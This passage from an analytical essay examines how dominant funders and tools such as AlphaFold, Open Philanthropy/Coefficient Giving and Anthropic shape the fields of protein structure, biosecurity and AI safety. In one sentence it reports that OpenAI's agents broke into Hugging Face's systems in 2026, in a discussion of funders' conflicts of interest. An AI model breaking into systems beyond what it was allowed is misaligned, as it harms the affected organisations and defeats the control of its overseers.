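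Other evidence suggests that AlphaFold drew experimenters towards familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold2 could predict with high confidence. When AlphaFold2 could predict the whole protein, experimenters deposited 41% more structures. All of the growth came from proteins that somebody had already solved, for which deposits rose by 64%. Deposits for unsolved proteins didn't increase, and structures with entirely new shapes became less common.

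The 41% rise in deposits that Mohnen and Gans found is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that deposits stayed level, because the first study compares proteins with each other and the second looks at the total. Suppose that well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins each receive 100 new structures a year, and that experimenters then move some of their effort from the poorly predicted proteins to the well-predicted ones. If the numbers become 117 and 83, the well-predicted proteins receive 41% more structures than the others, but the total is still 200. AlphaFold may therefore have redirected experimental work without increasing it.

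The studies also disagree about whether AlphaFold led researchers to explore more. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. They looked at the whole field over time, so their result could reflect another change around 2021, such as better electron microscopes. Mohnen and Gans avoid that problem by comparing proteins within the same years, but their method can't detect a change that affected all proteins equally. Both findings could be right if AlphaFold made exploration easier across the field but helped follow-up work more.

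AlphaFold clearly crowded in people who could use its predictions to work on questions it didn't answer. It is still unclear whether it also drew them to unfamiliar proteins. This matters because later programs will be trained on the structures that experimenters produce now. If those structures are mostly of familiar proteins, the programs will be least accurate for the proteins biologists know least about.

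### Grants, open tools and independent judges

AlphaFold could help so many groups because one biologist's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. A grant can only go to one group, and the funder decides which. A malaria scientist who disagreed with the Gates Foundation's priorities had to find other funding, but someone who thinks DeepMind has the wrong approach can still download AlphaFold without asking anybody. An organisation that gives away tools can therefore draw in critics and outsiders whom a funder might have rejected.

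Tools can also outlast the organisation's interest in the field. DeepMind's public database and prediction server stayed online after it broke up the AlphaFold team, whereas MacArthur's grantees still had salaries to pay when their grants ended. But a company can choose not to share its tools. Scientific American reports that the decision to make AlphaFold free caused friction inside Google because the tool brought in little direct revenue. The developers of AlphaFold3 did not promise to release the model for academic use until hundreds of scientists had signed a letter of protest.

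A funder's exit is good evidence of how much a field has come to depend on it, but poor evidence of what would have happened if it had never entered. MacArthur's exit is therefore not equivalent to the Gates Foundation's arrival in reverse. Other funders didn't replace MacArthur when it left, but without it they might have built up their own programmes over forty years, and the groups it funded might have learned to raise money elsewhere.

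The cases also differ in how easily outsiders could check the dominant organisation's work. CASP doesn't allow assessors to compete in the part of the contest they judge, and the correct answers stay hidden until the predictions are in. Other scientists could therefore trust AlphaFold2's results even while DeepMind was saying little about how it worked. Kochi was worried about malaria research proposals, which can't be checked against a correct answer, so reviewers have to rely on their own judgement. A funder can adopt CASP's rule against conflicts of interest, but the rule only works if there are enough qualified people who don't depend on the funder's money.

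## Biosecurity and its largest philanthropic funder

Qualified people who don't depend on the main funder are also scarce in biosecurity, the work of preventing and preparing for pandemics, biological attacks and laboratory accidents. Governments pay for most of this work, but Coefficient Giving, which entered the field as Open Philanthropy in about 2015, dominates private funding for research on the worst outbreaks. The main policy institutes that study these outbreaks all appear to have taken its money.

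### Sloan's ten years

Biosecurity did not exist as a profession in 2000, according to the synopsis of *Preparing for Bioterrorism* by Gronvall (2012). Two American foundations began funding it that year. One was the Carnegie Corporation, which paid for work to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons, because the treaty has no system for checking that states comply. Progress on the treaty remained slow, and Carnegie Corporation (2009) says it had to look for a new direction.

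The other was the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, whose broader programme spent $44.1 million over ten years. According to the Sloan Foundation, the money went to a public campaign on emergency preparedness, Interpol training for police forces, an influential report on the misuse of biological research, and the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The synopsis of Gronvall's book calls Sloan the only US philanthropy willing to fund preparation for bioterrorism. That may be narrowly true, since Carnegie's first grants went to treaty work, but the Pittsburgh centre that Sloan had funded published the book.

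Sloan also gives its programme some of the credit for a rise of more than 2,000% in federal biodefence funding between 2000 and 2010. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001 explain the rise much better, though Sloan's grantees may have influenced how officials spent the money.

The end of Sloan's programme is better evidence about crowding out than most funders' exits. The programme's director, Paula Olsiewski, explained in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that Sloan typically funds a subject for ten years. Its exit was therefore not due to a loss of faith in the field, whereas MacArthur may have left nuclear security for that reason.

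Few new donors arrived after 2010, as some should have if Sloan had been keeping them out. Carnegie and MacArthur had also stopped funding biosecurity, and GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014) found only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which had spent about $1.5 million in 2011. Some grants from other foundations were very small, such as the $155,000 that the Ford Foundation gave the University of Maryland in 2009 for work on the oversight of dangerous pathogens. Tom Inglesby, who led the Pittsburgh centre, told GiveWell that many people had left the field. But shrinking federal biosecurity budgets probably explain some of those departures, and Olsiewski said that many of Sloan's grantees were still working in the field.

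The US government still spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, although less than 10% of that went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. Inglesby complained that researchers had lost the foundation money that let them do independent work, which might have informed the government's own work.

### How large a share

In early 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $16 million over three years to the same centre, by then at Johns Hopkins University. That is about $5.3 million a year, more than the $4.4 million a year that Sloan's whole programme had averaged, before allowing for inflation. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* reports that Open Philanthropy wanted to address a shortage of people working on global catastrophic biological risks and a shortage of independent policy research on biosecurity of any kind.

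*Global catastrophic biological risks* (GCBRs) are sudden, widespread disasters that governments and the private sector together could not control, according to a definition quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*. People who study GCBRs are mainly concerned with disasters much worse than Covid-19, which killed millions of people.

Other donors were entering the field at the same time. The 2014 Ebola outbreak had increased their interest, and CEPI, a new vaccine coalition, had already raised about $490 million from governments and foundations. So the growth in total funding can't all be due to Open Philanthropy.

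Open Philanthropy's share of biosecurity philanthropy depends heavily on how the field is defined. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 estimate, put all philanthropic spending on disease outbreaks at about $1 billion a year. Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million of this, or 3%, while the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each gave more than $300 million. But only four of the funders that gave at least $1 million focused on global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), and Open Philanthropy supplied 70% of their combined $43 million. If those four provided about 80% of all philanthropic money for GCBRs, as the author thought, Open Philanthropy's share was about 56%. The author spent about 40 hours on the estimate and expected the totals to be right only to within a factor of two or three.

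Open Philanthropy was therefore a minor donor to work on infectious disease but a dominant one for GCBRs. It has since grown and been renamed Coefficient Giving. In April 2026 it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a total of more than $260 million across over 140 grants. That is about 5% of the more than $5 billion it has directed to all causes since 2014, according to *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million*. A small change in the funder's priorities could therefore have a drastic effect on the field.

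Grantees have more alternative funders than they did in 2024. Protection against engineered pandemics is one of four areas in an OpenAI Foundation programme that was finalising more than $130 million in grants in mid-2026 (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. An early grant of $3.4 million funds a study of whether AI systems' test scores reflect what they can do in a real biology laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

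New money can bring new conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that Coefficient had supported, received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation to detect new pathogens within three days instead of fourteen. SecureBio also assesses the biological risks of OpenAI's models. It says the grant can pay only for detection, and that the team assessing models has separate leadership and budgets. These precautions are sensible, but SecureBio as a whole now has more to lose by offending OpenAI.

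### Lentzos's critique

In 2019, when Open Philanthropy had been in the field for about four years, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, warned that its money might "irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking". She argued that large grants were drawing scarce experts towards GCBRs and giving a few chosen groups too much influence. She also objected that Open Philanthropy did not answer to any state, and that its power had grown faster than academics could study its effects. (Arata Kochi had complained about the Gates Foundation's influence on malaria research in similar terms.)

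Lentzos wrote that Open Philanthropy's grants were "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity". This is most plausible in the short run, since it takes years to become an experienced researcher. Over a longer period, the number of experts changes with funding. People left the field after 2010, when funding fell, and Open Philanthropy later paid for newcomers' degrees, independent study and career changes. Someone who had discussed Open Philanthropy's arrival with biosecurity researchers reported that it had brought in new people and redirected established ones. The researchers were pleased to have a major new funder, but wary of how suddenly it had changed which topics could get funding. They thought global catastrophic biological risks deserved attention, but not so much that other research suffered.

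Some researchers may have moved to global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) because they were convinced the topic was important. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* argues that existing work often overlooks risks of this size. An intelligent researcher who considers two topics about equally valuable will naturally choose the one with a grant, though one defender of Open Philanthropy thought it inconsistent to praise the researchers' intelligence and also suggest that a rich donor had easily swayed them. A better test of conviction than intelligence would be whether researchers stayed with GCBRs after another funder offered them as much to work on something else.

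Lentzos thought the shift was harmful mainly because GCBRs are "among the least likely" of biological risks, but low probability alone doesn't show that they deserve less money. If one kind of outbreak is 1,000 times less likely than another but would kill 10,000 times as many people, it accounts for ten times as many expected deaths. Lentzos has also argued that terrorists have neither the ability nor much desire to make such weapons, and that attention should go to states. This objection is stronger because it disputes how the funder assesses the threats as well as how it weighs them.

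### Redirected researchers and new ones

The number of people working on GCBRs does not measure how much redirection occurred. Suppose a field has 100 experienced researchers, 10 of them working on GCBRs, and a new funder raises that number to 50. If 30 of the additional 40 come from outside the field, 80 people still work on other topics. If all 40 come from inside it, only 50 do. Both cases end with 50 people working on GCBRs, but in the second the funder has drawn away 40 of the 90 researchers who worked on other topics.

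To distinguish newcomers from redirected researchers, an analyst would need to know what each grantee's staff had published before the first grant. Newcomers would have no earlier work on biosecurity, while redirected researchers would have worked on other parts of it. Some researchers would have changed topics without a grant, so the analyst would also need a comparison group, ideally applicants who narrowly missed one. Coefficient publishes a database of its grants, but it names the recipient organisations without showing what their staff did before, and outsiders don't have a list of rejected applicants. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis, so the claim that Open Philanthropy drew researchers away from other topics is neither established nor refuted.

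### Influence, accountability and scrutiny

The complaint about a few influential grantees has some support. The 2024 estimate's author had trouble finding GCBR work outside effective altruism except at a handful of policy institutes, all of which seemed to have received Open Philanthropy funding.

Defenders replied that every funder steers research. Sloan did so by inviting proposals from a small number of people and organisations. One of its main grantees was the centre that later received Open Philanthropy's $16 million, so in this respect Open Philanthropy reinforced an existing concentration. Coefficient's 2026 call for proposals was more open than Sloan's process, since anyone could apply with a statement of up to 500 words. However, several funders with different aims can partly offset one another's influence, but not when one of them supplies most of the money. The reply is therefore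 stronger for biosecurity as a whole than for GCBRs.

On accountability, one participant in a debate about the article argued that elected governments think only a few years ahead and neglect foreigners and future generations, so private donors are well placed to fund what governments ignore. This is a good reason to welcome private money, but it doesn't provide a way to correct a donor's mistakes. How much that matters depends on what the donor funds. Governments can disregard a study they disagree with, but would find it harder to disregard a donor that helped pay for the World Health Organization or for implementing the biological weapons treaty.

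Support from AI companies now raises the same question. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' contribution will come as credits and access to models, not cash. The government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says the lab will be an independent nonprofit. The lab will still rely on the two companies for some of its most important tools.

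Lentzos's complaint about scrutiny is the best supported of the four, because people with ties to Open Philanthropy did much of the later analysis. The 2024 estimate came from someone working under contract to Open Philanthropy, though the views were the author's own. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors by Ruhl, concludes that governments and traditional philanthropists disproportionately neglect the worst threats. Ruhl wrote it at another organisation but later joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team. Even a detailed criticism of secrecy in the field came from someone on an Open Philanthropy scholarship. None of this shows that the work is biased, and a funder that supports its critics deserves some credit. But Lentzos was asking for assessments by people with no such ties. A survey of leading biosecurity researchers would be a good start, and it would be more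 credible if Hewlett paid for it than if Coefficient did.

### Secrecy as a barrier to entry

Scrutiny is harder in biosecurity than in most fields because some of the reasoning is secret. An *information hazard* is true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as details that would help someone start a pandemic. In *Biosecurity at Open Phil*, an online discussion, the head of the programme says there are norms against brainstorming about such hazards in public and asks anyone with a concern to get in touch privately.

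The case for this caution is strong. A withheld detail can still be published later, but nobody can take back a dangerous one once it is public. One careless person can undo everyone else's restraint, and even a public argument about whether something is dangerous draws attention to it. Much useful work also doesn't need the details. In the guide, Ruhl favours measures that don't depend on the particular threat, and argues that donors can discuss these without revealing anything harmful. Protective masks, for example, are useful against many different pathogens.

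But someone deciding whether to enter the field needs to know how large the risk is, and estimates differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, specialists put the chance that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at about 0.01%. An outsider can't easily tell whether the specialists know something important or have spent too long talking to people who share their assumptions. In the earlier model of entry, a newcomer had to estimate how likely the incumbent was to succeed and how much their own approach differed from the incumbent's, but secrecy hides much of the evidence for both.

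Newcomers therefore tend to defer to senior people. One biosecurity researcher complained that junior colleagues kept to a short list of approved ideas and too often asked whether to work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light for disinfecting air. This deference concentrates effort on a few approaches even if the funder would pay for others. People who might have challenged the priorities can't do so effectively. One sceptical academic said that senior effective altruists refused a request for the details behind their estimates and rejected a suggestion that a government agency assess the evidence independently.

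A dominant funder makes the problem worse. The scholarship holder who criticised the field's secrecy wrote that Open Philanthropy controlled access to all community-building on biosecurity within effective altruism, and that its staff had too little time to explain their thinking in person. A newcomer who disagreed with the priorities had to persuade its staff without knowing how they had reached their conclusions.

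Access to tools is starting to work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an advanced biology model available for biodefence only to vetted developers and US government partners. The restriction is reasonable for a model that could help an attacker, but an independent researcher with no track record will probably find it harder to pass the vetting than an established institute will.

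### Letting outsiders check

Some of the silence is unnecessary. A grantmaker at Effective Giving, which also funds GCBR work, admitted that the organisation's lack of openness had much to do with staff time, relations with donors and public image. Funders could explain more of their reasoning on questions that pose no information hazard, such as how they compare two ways of strengthening the norm against biological weapons.

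People in biosecurity have suggested clearer rules and more controlled ways to hold discussions. Chris Bakerlee, now at Coefficient, and Tessa Alexanian wrote guidance for reading groups and people new to the field, but it doesn't cover blog posts, shared documents or conversations with AI systems, nor can it settle experts' disagreements about what is dangerous. In 2011, for instance, a US advisory board opposed publishing the methods of some influenza experiments that later appeared in print.

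Another suggestion is a hotline that newcomers could call before they discuss something sensitive, so that they don't avoid harmless subjects out of fear. But if the dominant funder ran it, it would gain even more control over what people discuss. A private online forum with vetted members would let more people criticise one another's reasoning, but leaks would be more likely.

A small panel of outside reviewers may be a better compromise. Suppose each reviewer of a secret threat assessment has a 10% chance of finding a serious error in it and a 0.1% chance of leaking it. Five reviewers have a 41% chance of finding the error and a 0.5% chance of a leak. With twenty, the chances are 88% and 2%. Another twenty would almost double the risk of a leak but add only 11 percentage points to the chance of finding the error. The best number depends on how much damage a leak could do, but it is more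 than zero unless a leak would be catastrophic. The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently, so the panel would need people from outside the funder's circle of grantees, perhaps government scientists with security clearances.

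## AI safety's dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving also dominates AI safety funding and will probably supply more than half of all grants in the field in 2026. Jack Lewars, an adviser to wealthy donors, argued that year that people with new fortunes from AI companies should build rivals to it. He compared a 2027 in which Coefficient has doubled in size with one in which there are two funders, each as big as Coefficient is now. He prefers the second, although the total amount of money is the same.

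Lewars would benefit if donors agreed with him. He runs Ultra Philanthropy, which advises donors on where to give, and a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year and could use much more. He disclosed both interests and told readers to discount his argument accordingly. He doesn't want Coefficient to shrink, and his case also covers global health and farm animal welfare. It has five premises:

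1. A grantee's survival can depend on the judgement of one programme officer.
2. The dominant funder's blind spots become the field's blind spots.
3. If that funder collapsed or fell into disgrace, everyone would suffer at once.
4. No single funder is good at making grants of every size.
5. The dominant funder decides which ideas and organisations anyone considers at all.

### Testing the premises

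Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A second funder could make grantees less anxious. If a programme officer has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a good grant, and a second funder independently has the same chance, the grantee loses both grants only 1% of the time. But the second funder must have money to spare. When MacArthur left nuclear security, the other funders could have replaced half of its grants but mostly didn't. A second funder like Coefficient would therefore protect a single grantee from a bad decision much better than it would protect the whole field from Coefficient's departure.

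The best evidence about blind spots comes from Coefficient Giving's own staff, who admit in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they were slow to act on their view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable. They were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of this research. That fund is much smaller than Coefficient and gave only about $15 million in 2025, so it was able to act sooner but not to fill the gap.

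A second funder will notice things the first misses only if its staff think differently, and it may hire people who share the views of Coefficient's staff. Lewars replies that there are plenty of capable people elsewhere, including about 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. This is a good answer for global health, but few aid professionals can judge a proposal for controlling an advanced AI system.

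Lewars illustrates the danger of a funder collapsing with the FTX Foundation, which did great damage when it failed even though it supplied a fairly small part of the field's money. If each of two equal funders has a 5% chance of collapsing within ten years, independently of the other, the chance that both collapse is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. On average, the field loses as much money as it would with a single funder facing the same 5% risk. Having two is still safer, because a field can usually keep its best groups going after losing half its money, but not after losing all of it.

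Lewars thinks a funder shouldn't assess $100 million grants alongside $100,000 ones, because they call for different speeds and amounts of checking. Coefficient seems to agree. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, which decides on such grants in 12 days on average, according to Manifund. Coefficient allows up to three months for its remaining open calls. But over a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from a single Coefficient grant. Lewars's point is therefore a better argument for small specialist funders, which a large funder can pay for, than for a second large one.

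Coefficient may be gaining influence over which ideas people in the field consider. It finds most of its grantees through its own research, and its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they had closed an open call to spend more time recruiting people to fill gaps they had identified. This makes sense if they know what the field needs, but an outsider with an idea nobody at Coefficient has had now has fewer ways to propose it. Outsiders can take some of these ideas to other funders. Jaan Tallinn, for example, wants to fund work on speed limits and off-switches for AI.

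### Staff, mistakes and duplicate grants

A new funder needs experienced grantmakers, who are easiest to find at existing funders. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of Coefficient's senior staff to lead its work on disease. It also hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, and four months later Schmidt's website still listed no successor. If new funders mostly recruit this way, the field gets more funders but no more people who can assess proposals.

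New funders will probably also make worse decisions at first. Suppose a new funder's grants do 20% less good than Coefficient's for three years, then 5% more because it notices projects that Coefficient misses. Making up the early loss would take another twelve years, which is a long time for anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years.

That calculation assumes that Coefficient could have spent the money instead. Lewars doubts this because he thinks no large funder can more than double its grants in a year. Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 total, but half of that is its allocation to GiveWell. If the money would otherwise go unspent for years, a funder whose grants do 20% less good is still well worth having.

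Duplicate grants are easier to prevent. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a faster programme called Lightspeed Grants, which had many of the same applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that Lightspeed set its grant amounts first and the fund then took them into account. Coordination may be harder between funders that don't share a donor.

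### The unilateralist's curse

Several independent funders are more likely than one to pay for something harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain that when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, its most optimistic member decides for everyone. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and only one landowner had to expect little harm for the release to happen.

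If each of N funders has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table assumes that each funder approves 10% of harmful projects and 60% of good ones.

| Number of funders | Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful project gets money | Chance that a good project gets money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 60% |
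| 2 | 1 | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 15 | 1 | 79% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 91% |

A second funder raises a good project's chance of being funded by 24 percentage points and a harmful project's by 9. If nine out of ten proposals are good, the second funder is worth having unless a harmful project does more than 24 times as much damage as a good one does good. Going from five funders to fifteen raises a good project's chance by only one point and a harmful project's by 38. With the same mix of proposals, that is worthwhile only if a harmful project does less than about a quarter as much damage as a good one does good.

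Lewars accepts that the unilateralist's curse is a serious problem, particularly in AI safety, where a funder could easily support something dangerous by accident. But he expects fewer than fifteen funders of Coefficient's size, and thinks that a handful who consult one another would largely avoid the curse. A lone funder can also make a harmful grant, and has no funder of similar size to dissuade it.

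The bottom row of the table supports him. Five funders who require two approvals do better than a single funder on both counts. However, requiring two approvals is a stricter rule than sharing information. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know, and that sharing the information can itself be the dangerous act. They propose that anyone who could act alone should be less willing to do so. In one of their models, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if they estimate that the benefit is above zero. If four people could each act and can't consult each other, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

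If funders compare notes too early and four of them copy the fifth, a good project's chance of being funded falls back to 60%. Funders should therefore reach their own views before they ask what the others think. The *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript* includes a proposal for a trusted third party that would know who had rejected each project and put cautious funders in touch with them. Funders who didn't ask would still judge independently.

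The curse matters less for expensive projects, since one enthusiast may not be able to pay for them. It can also occur within a large organisation if any programme officer can approve a grant alone.

### Why Coefficient wants more funders

Coefficient itself argued for more funders in October 2025. It told outside donors that it could typically point them to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the least valuable ones Good Ventures still made.

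This describes good projects that nobody had yet paid for, so it isn't evidence of crowding in. Coefficient leaves some of them unfunded because Good Ventures, its main donor, doesn't want to support them. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. One forum post on where to donate estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in one Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

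Coefficient couldn't fill other gaps however much it spent, because they depend on who the donor is. A right-of-centre policy group is more persuasive if its donors are right of centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors.

Many of Coefficient's best grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so an outside dollar can allow them to accept about one more from Good Ventures. Suppose a dollar to such a group does m times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. The outside dollar does m, and Good Ventures' dollar does m instead of 1, so the total gain is 2m − 1. If m is 1, the match adds nothing. If m is 1.5 the gain is 2, and if m is 3 it is 5. Where a full match applies, Coefficient's range of 2 to 5 therefore requires only that the groups be 1.5 to 3 times as good as its marginal grantees. In these cases an outside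 donor draws in the dominant organisation's money, rather than the reverse.

Coefficient may also crowd in donors. Its staff advise more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety, and it has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts. But some of those people would have given anyway.

The 2-to-5 figure comes from an appeal to donors, and Coefficient published no calculation with it. It is also out of date, because other funders expect to give about five times as much in 2026 as in 2025 and have probably filled some of the best gaps. Coefficient also argued that the field as a whole was short of money, since climate philanthropy received about 20 times as much. That comparison is weak evidence of what the next dollar would achieve in either field.

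### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads decisions

Donors can also spread decisions among several people without setting up several large funders. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators called recommenders compete for the donors' money. For each application they assess, they draw a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders they trust. Software turns the curves into proposed grants, and everyone can discuss and revise them before the donors make the final decision.

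Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that recommenders often disagree. It recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and nearly all of this came from three recommenders who focused on freedom. The six in the main group gave it less than $50,000. The three who focused on fairness gave it nothing, as did a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views.

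The fund deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody quite likes. This protects unusual ideas from a single funder's blind spots, but it also recreates the unilateralist's curse inside the fund. The donors' final say is one check on this, and in 2026 the fund added a second, a panel of nine outside organisations that gives non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

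Applicants who can't wait for a full round can ask for a *speculation grant*. About 40 people, called speculators, can each approve these grants alone, usually from a budget of about $400,000. The recommenders later assess the grants, and speculators who chose well get more to give. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives an example in which a speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant. The recommenders judge the grant to be as valuable as $33,000 spent on the best project in the round. The donor triples this value, so the speculator's budget becomes $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

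The small budgets limit the harm one speculator can do. But the system rewards speculators for predicting what the recommenders will like, so 40 speculators may provide far fewer than 40 independent opinions.

The fund also has practical problems. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complained of poor software, inexperienced evaluators and a five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions. The head of the organisation that runs the fund replied that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May alone. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), a recommender in four rounds, agreed with the specific criticisms but still viewed the fund positively overall. The critic also suspected that the fund crowds out similar efforts, so even a counterweight to a dominant funder may discourage newcomers.

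### Lightcone Commons and Project Tailwind

The fund didn't discourage Oliver Habryka, who had helped design its method, from competing with it. His *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a rival platform in July, open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors rank projects, evaluators or both, and those who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $3 million and another with $1 million both want to give a project its first $100,000. The larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. If only the smaller donor wants to give the project another $50,000, that donor pays all of it, so each gives $75,000 in total.

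This rule prevents duplicate grants without requiring donors to agree on anything else. Nobody on the platform can block another donor's grant, so the platform relies on debate among the evaluators to expose harmful projects. Evaluators receive 2% of the money given on their advice. This pays for careful work but also gives them a reason to recommend spending when a donor might do better to wait.

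At least five of the platform's fifteen evaluators confirmed by November 2026 had also been speculators for the older fund, including Habryka, Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Donors can bring their own evaluators, which would add more independence than another panel chosen from the same circle.

In September 2026, Coefficient responded to the shortage of organisations by launching Project Tailwind, a call for founders. The project offers $200,000 to $2 million to start an organisation and more than $200 million to the largest. This could crowd in many new research groups, including some whose founders had held back for lack of money. But each would begin with Coefficient as its funder, so the project could give the field a wider variety of employers while making it more dependent on Coefficient.

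### Shared donors and AI shares

These alternatives are more independent in how they choose grants than in where their money comes from. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round relies on Tallinn and on Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's main donors. Both also support Lightcone Commons. When it launched, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million.

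A project that Coefficient has rejected can still get Moskovitz's money through either of these routes if another evaluator likes it, so they reduce the harm from Coefficient's blind spots. They offer much less protection if Moskovitz's wealth collapses or his priorities change, since either could reduce the money available through Coefficient and both of these routes.

Much of the expected new money would come from a different source, shares in AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The estimate assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff have about $370 billion for philanthropy and give away a tenth of it each year. Only part of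 the new money would go to AI safety, but even 5% would be about $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient expects to give the field in 2026.

These donors would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook, but their own fortunes would depend heavily on Anthropic's shares. Lewars suggests a foundation for each of Anthropic's co-founders. If the shares halved, all of those foundations could lose much of their money at once. The earlier calculation, in which two funders had only a 0.25% chance of both collapsing, doesn't apply to funders that own the same shares.

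TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies just as those checks became more important. Both could happen if shares fell after a serious accident, or because competition had eliminated profits while the technology kept improving. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, the field might need less money.

Donors with AI shares also have a conflict of interest. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI helping to investigate. Redwood's main funder, Coefficient, had little to lose from supporting a conclusion that OpenAI disliked. A foundation whose money was in OpenAI shares might lose a great deal from the same conclusion. If such a foundation funded Redwood, Redwood might soften its report to protect its next grant, even if the foundation's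 staff didn't interfere. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how fast funding grows for groups that call for binding limits on AI companies and for groups whose work the companies find useful.

Coefficient and Good Ventures now give any shares from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they don't profit from companies affected by their policy grants. Outside donors who hold such shares still have a financial interest in those companies. Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, but it supplies only about a twentieth of the field's grants.

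## The gathering of AI safety researchers at one company

Anthropic employs many of the experienced researchers in AI safety, and its founders and staff may soon be among the field's largest donors. In an online debate about effective altruism and Anthropic, one participant claimed that over half of the movement's "talent-weighted" safety people work there, and later settled on about 55%.

That figure covers only people in the effective altruism community, and counts each of them in proportion to how talented the estimator thinks they are. The estimator had kept spreadsheets over several years and tried the number out on other people, but the debate includes neither the names nor the weights. Another participant doubted the figure, especially if it included people who don't do technical work. (A simple list of full-time staff had given the estimator an even higher share, which the estimator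 thought was an overcount.)

### Two headcounts

Anthropic's share is much smaller in public headcounts. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that 604 full-time-equivalent staff did technical safety research at 67 organisations. Of these, 40 were at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, while the largest employer, Britain's AI Security Institute, had 50. McAleese estimated each team's size from its website, LinkedIn and publications. Some readers found the company figures surprisingly low, and McAleese accepted that they could miss many people who work on safety only part of the time.

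A wider search by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai in early 2026 found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, out of 373 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column by Parmy Olson. The count included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug-hunting schemes. Anthropic said the figure "materially understates" its safety staff, because safety is part of every key team's work, but it wouldn't provide a better one.

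| Who is counted | At Anthropic | In total | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers (McAleese, 2025) | 40 | 604 | 7% |
| The same, with Glass.ai's figures for the AI companies | 119 | 892 | 13% |
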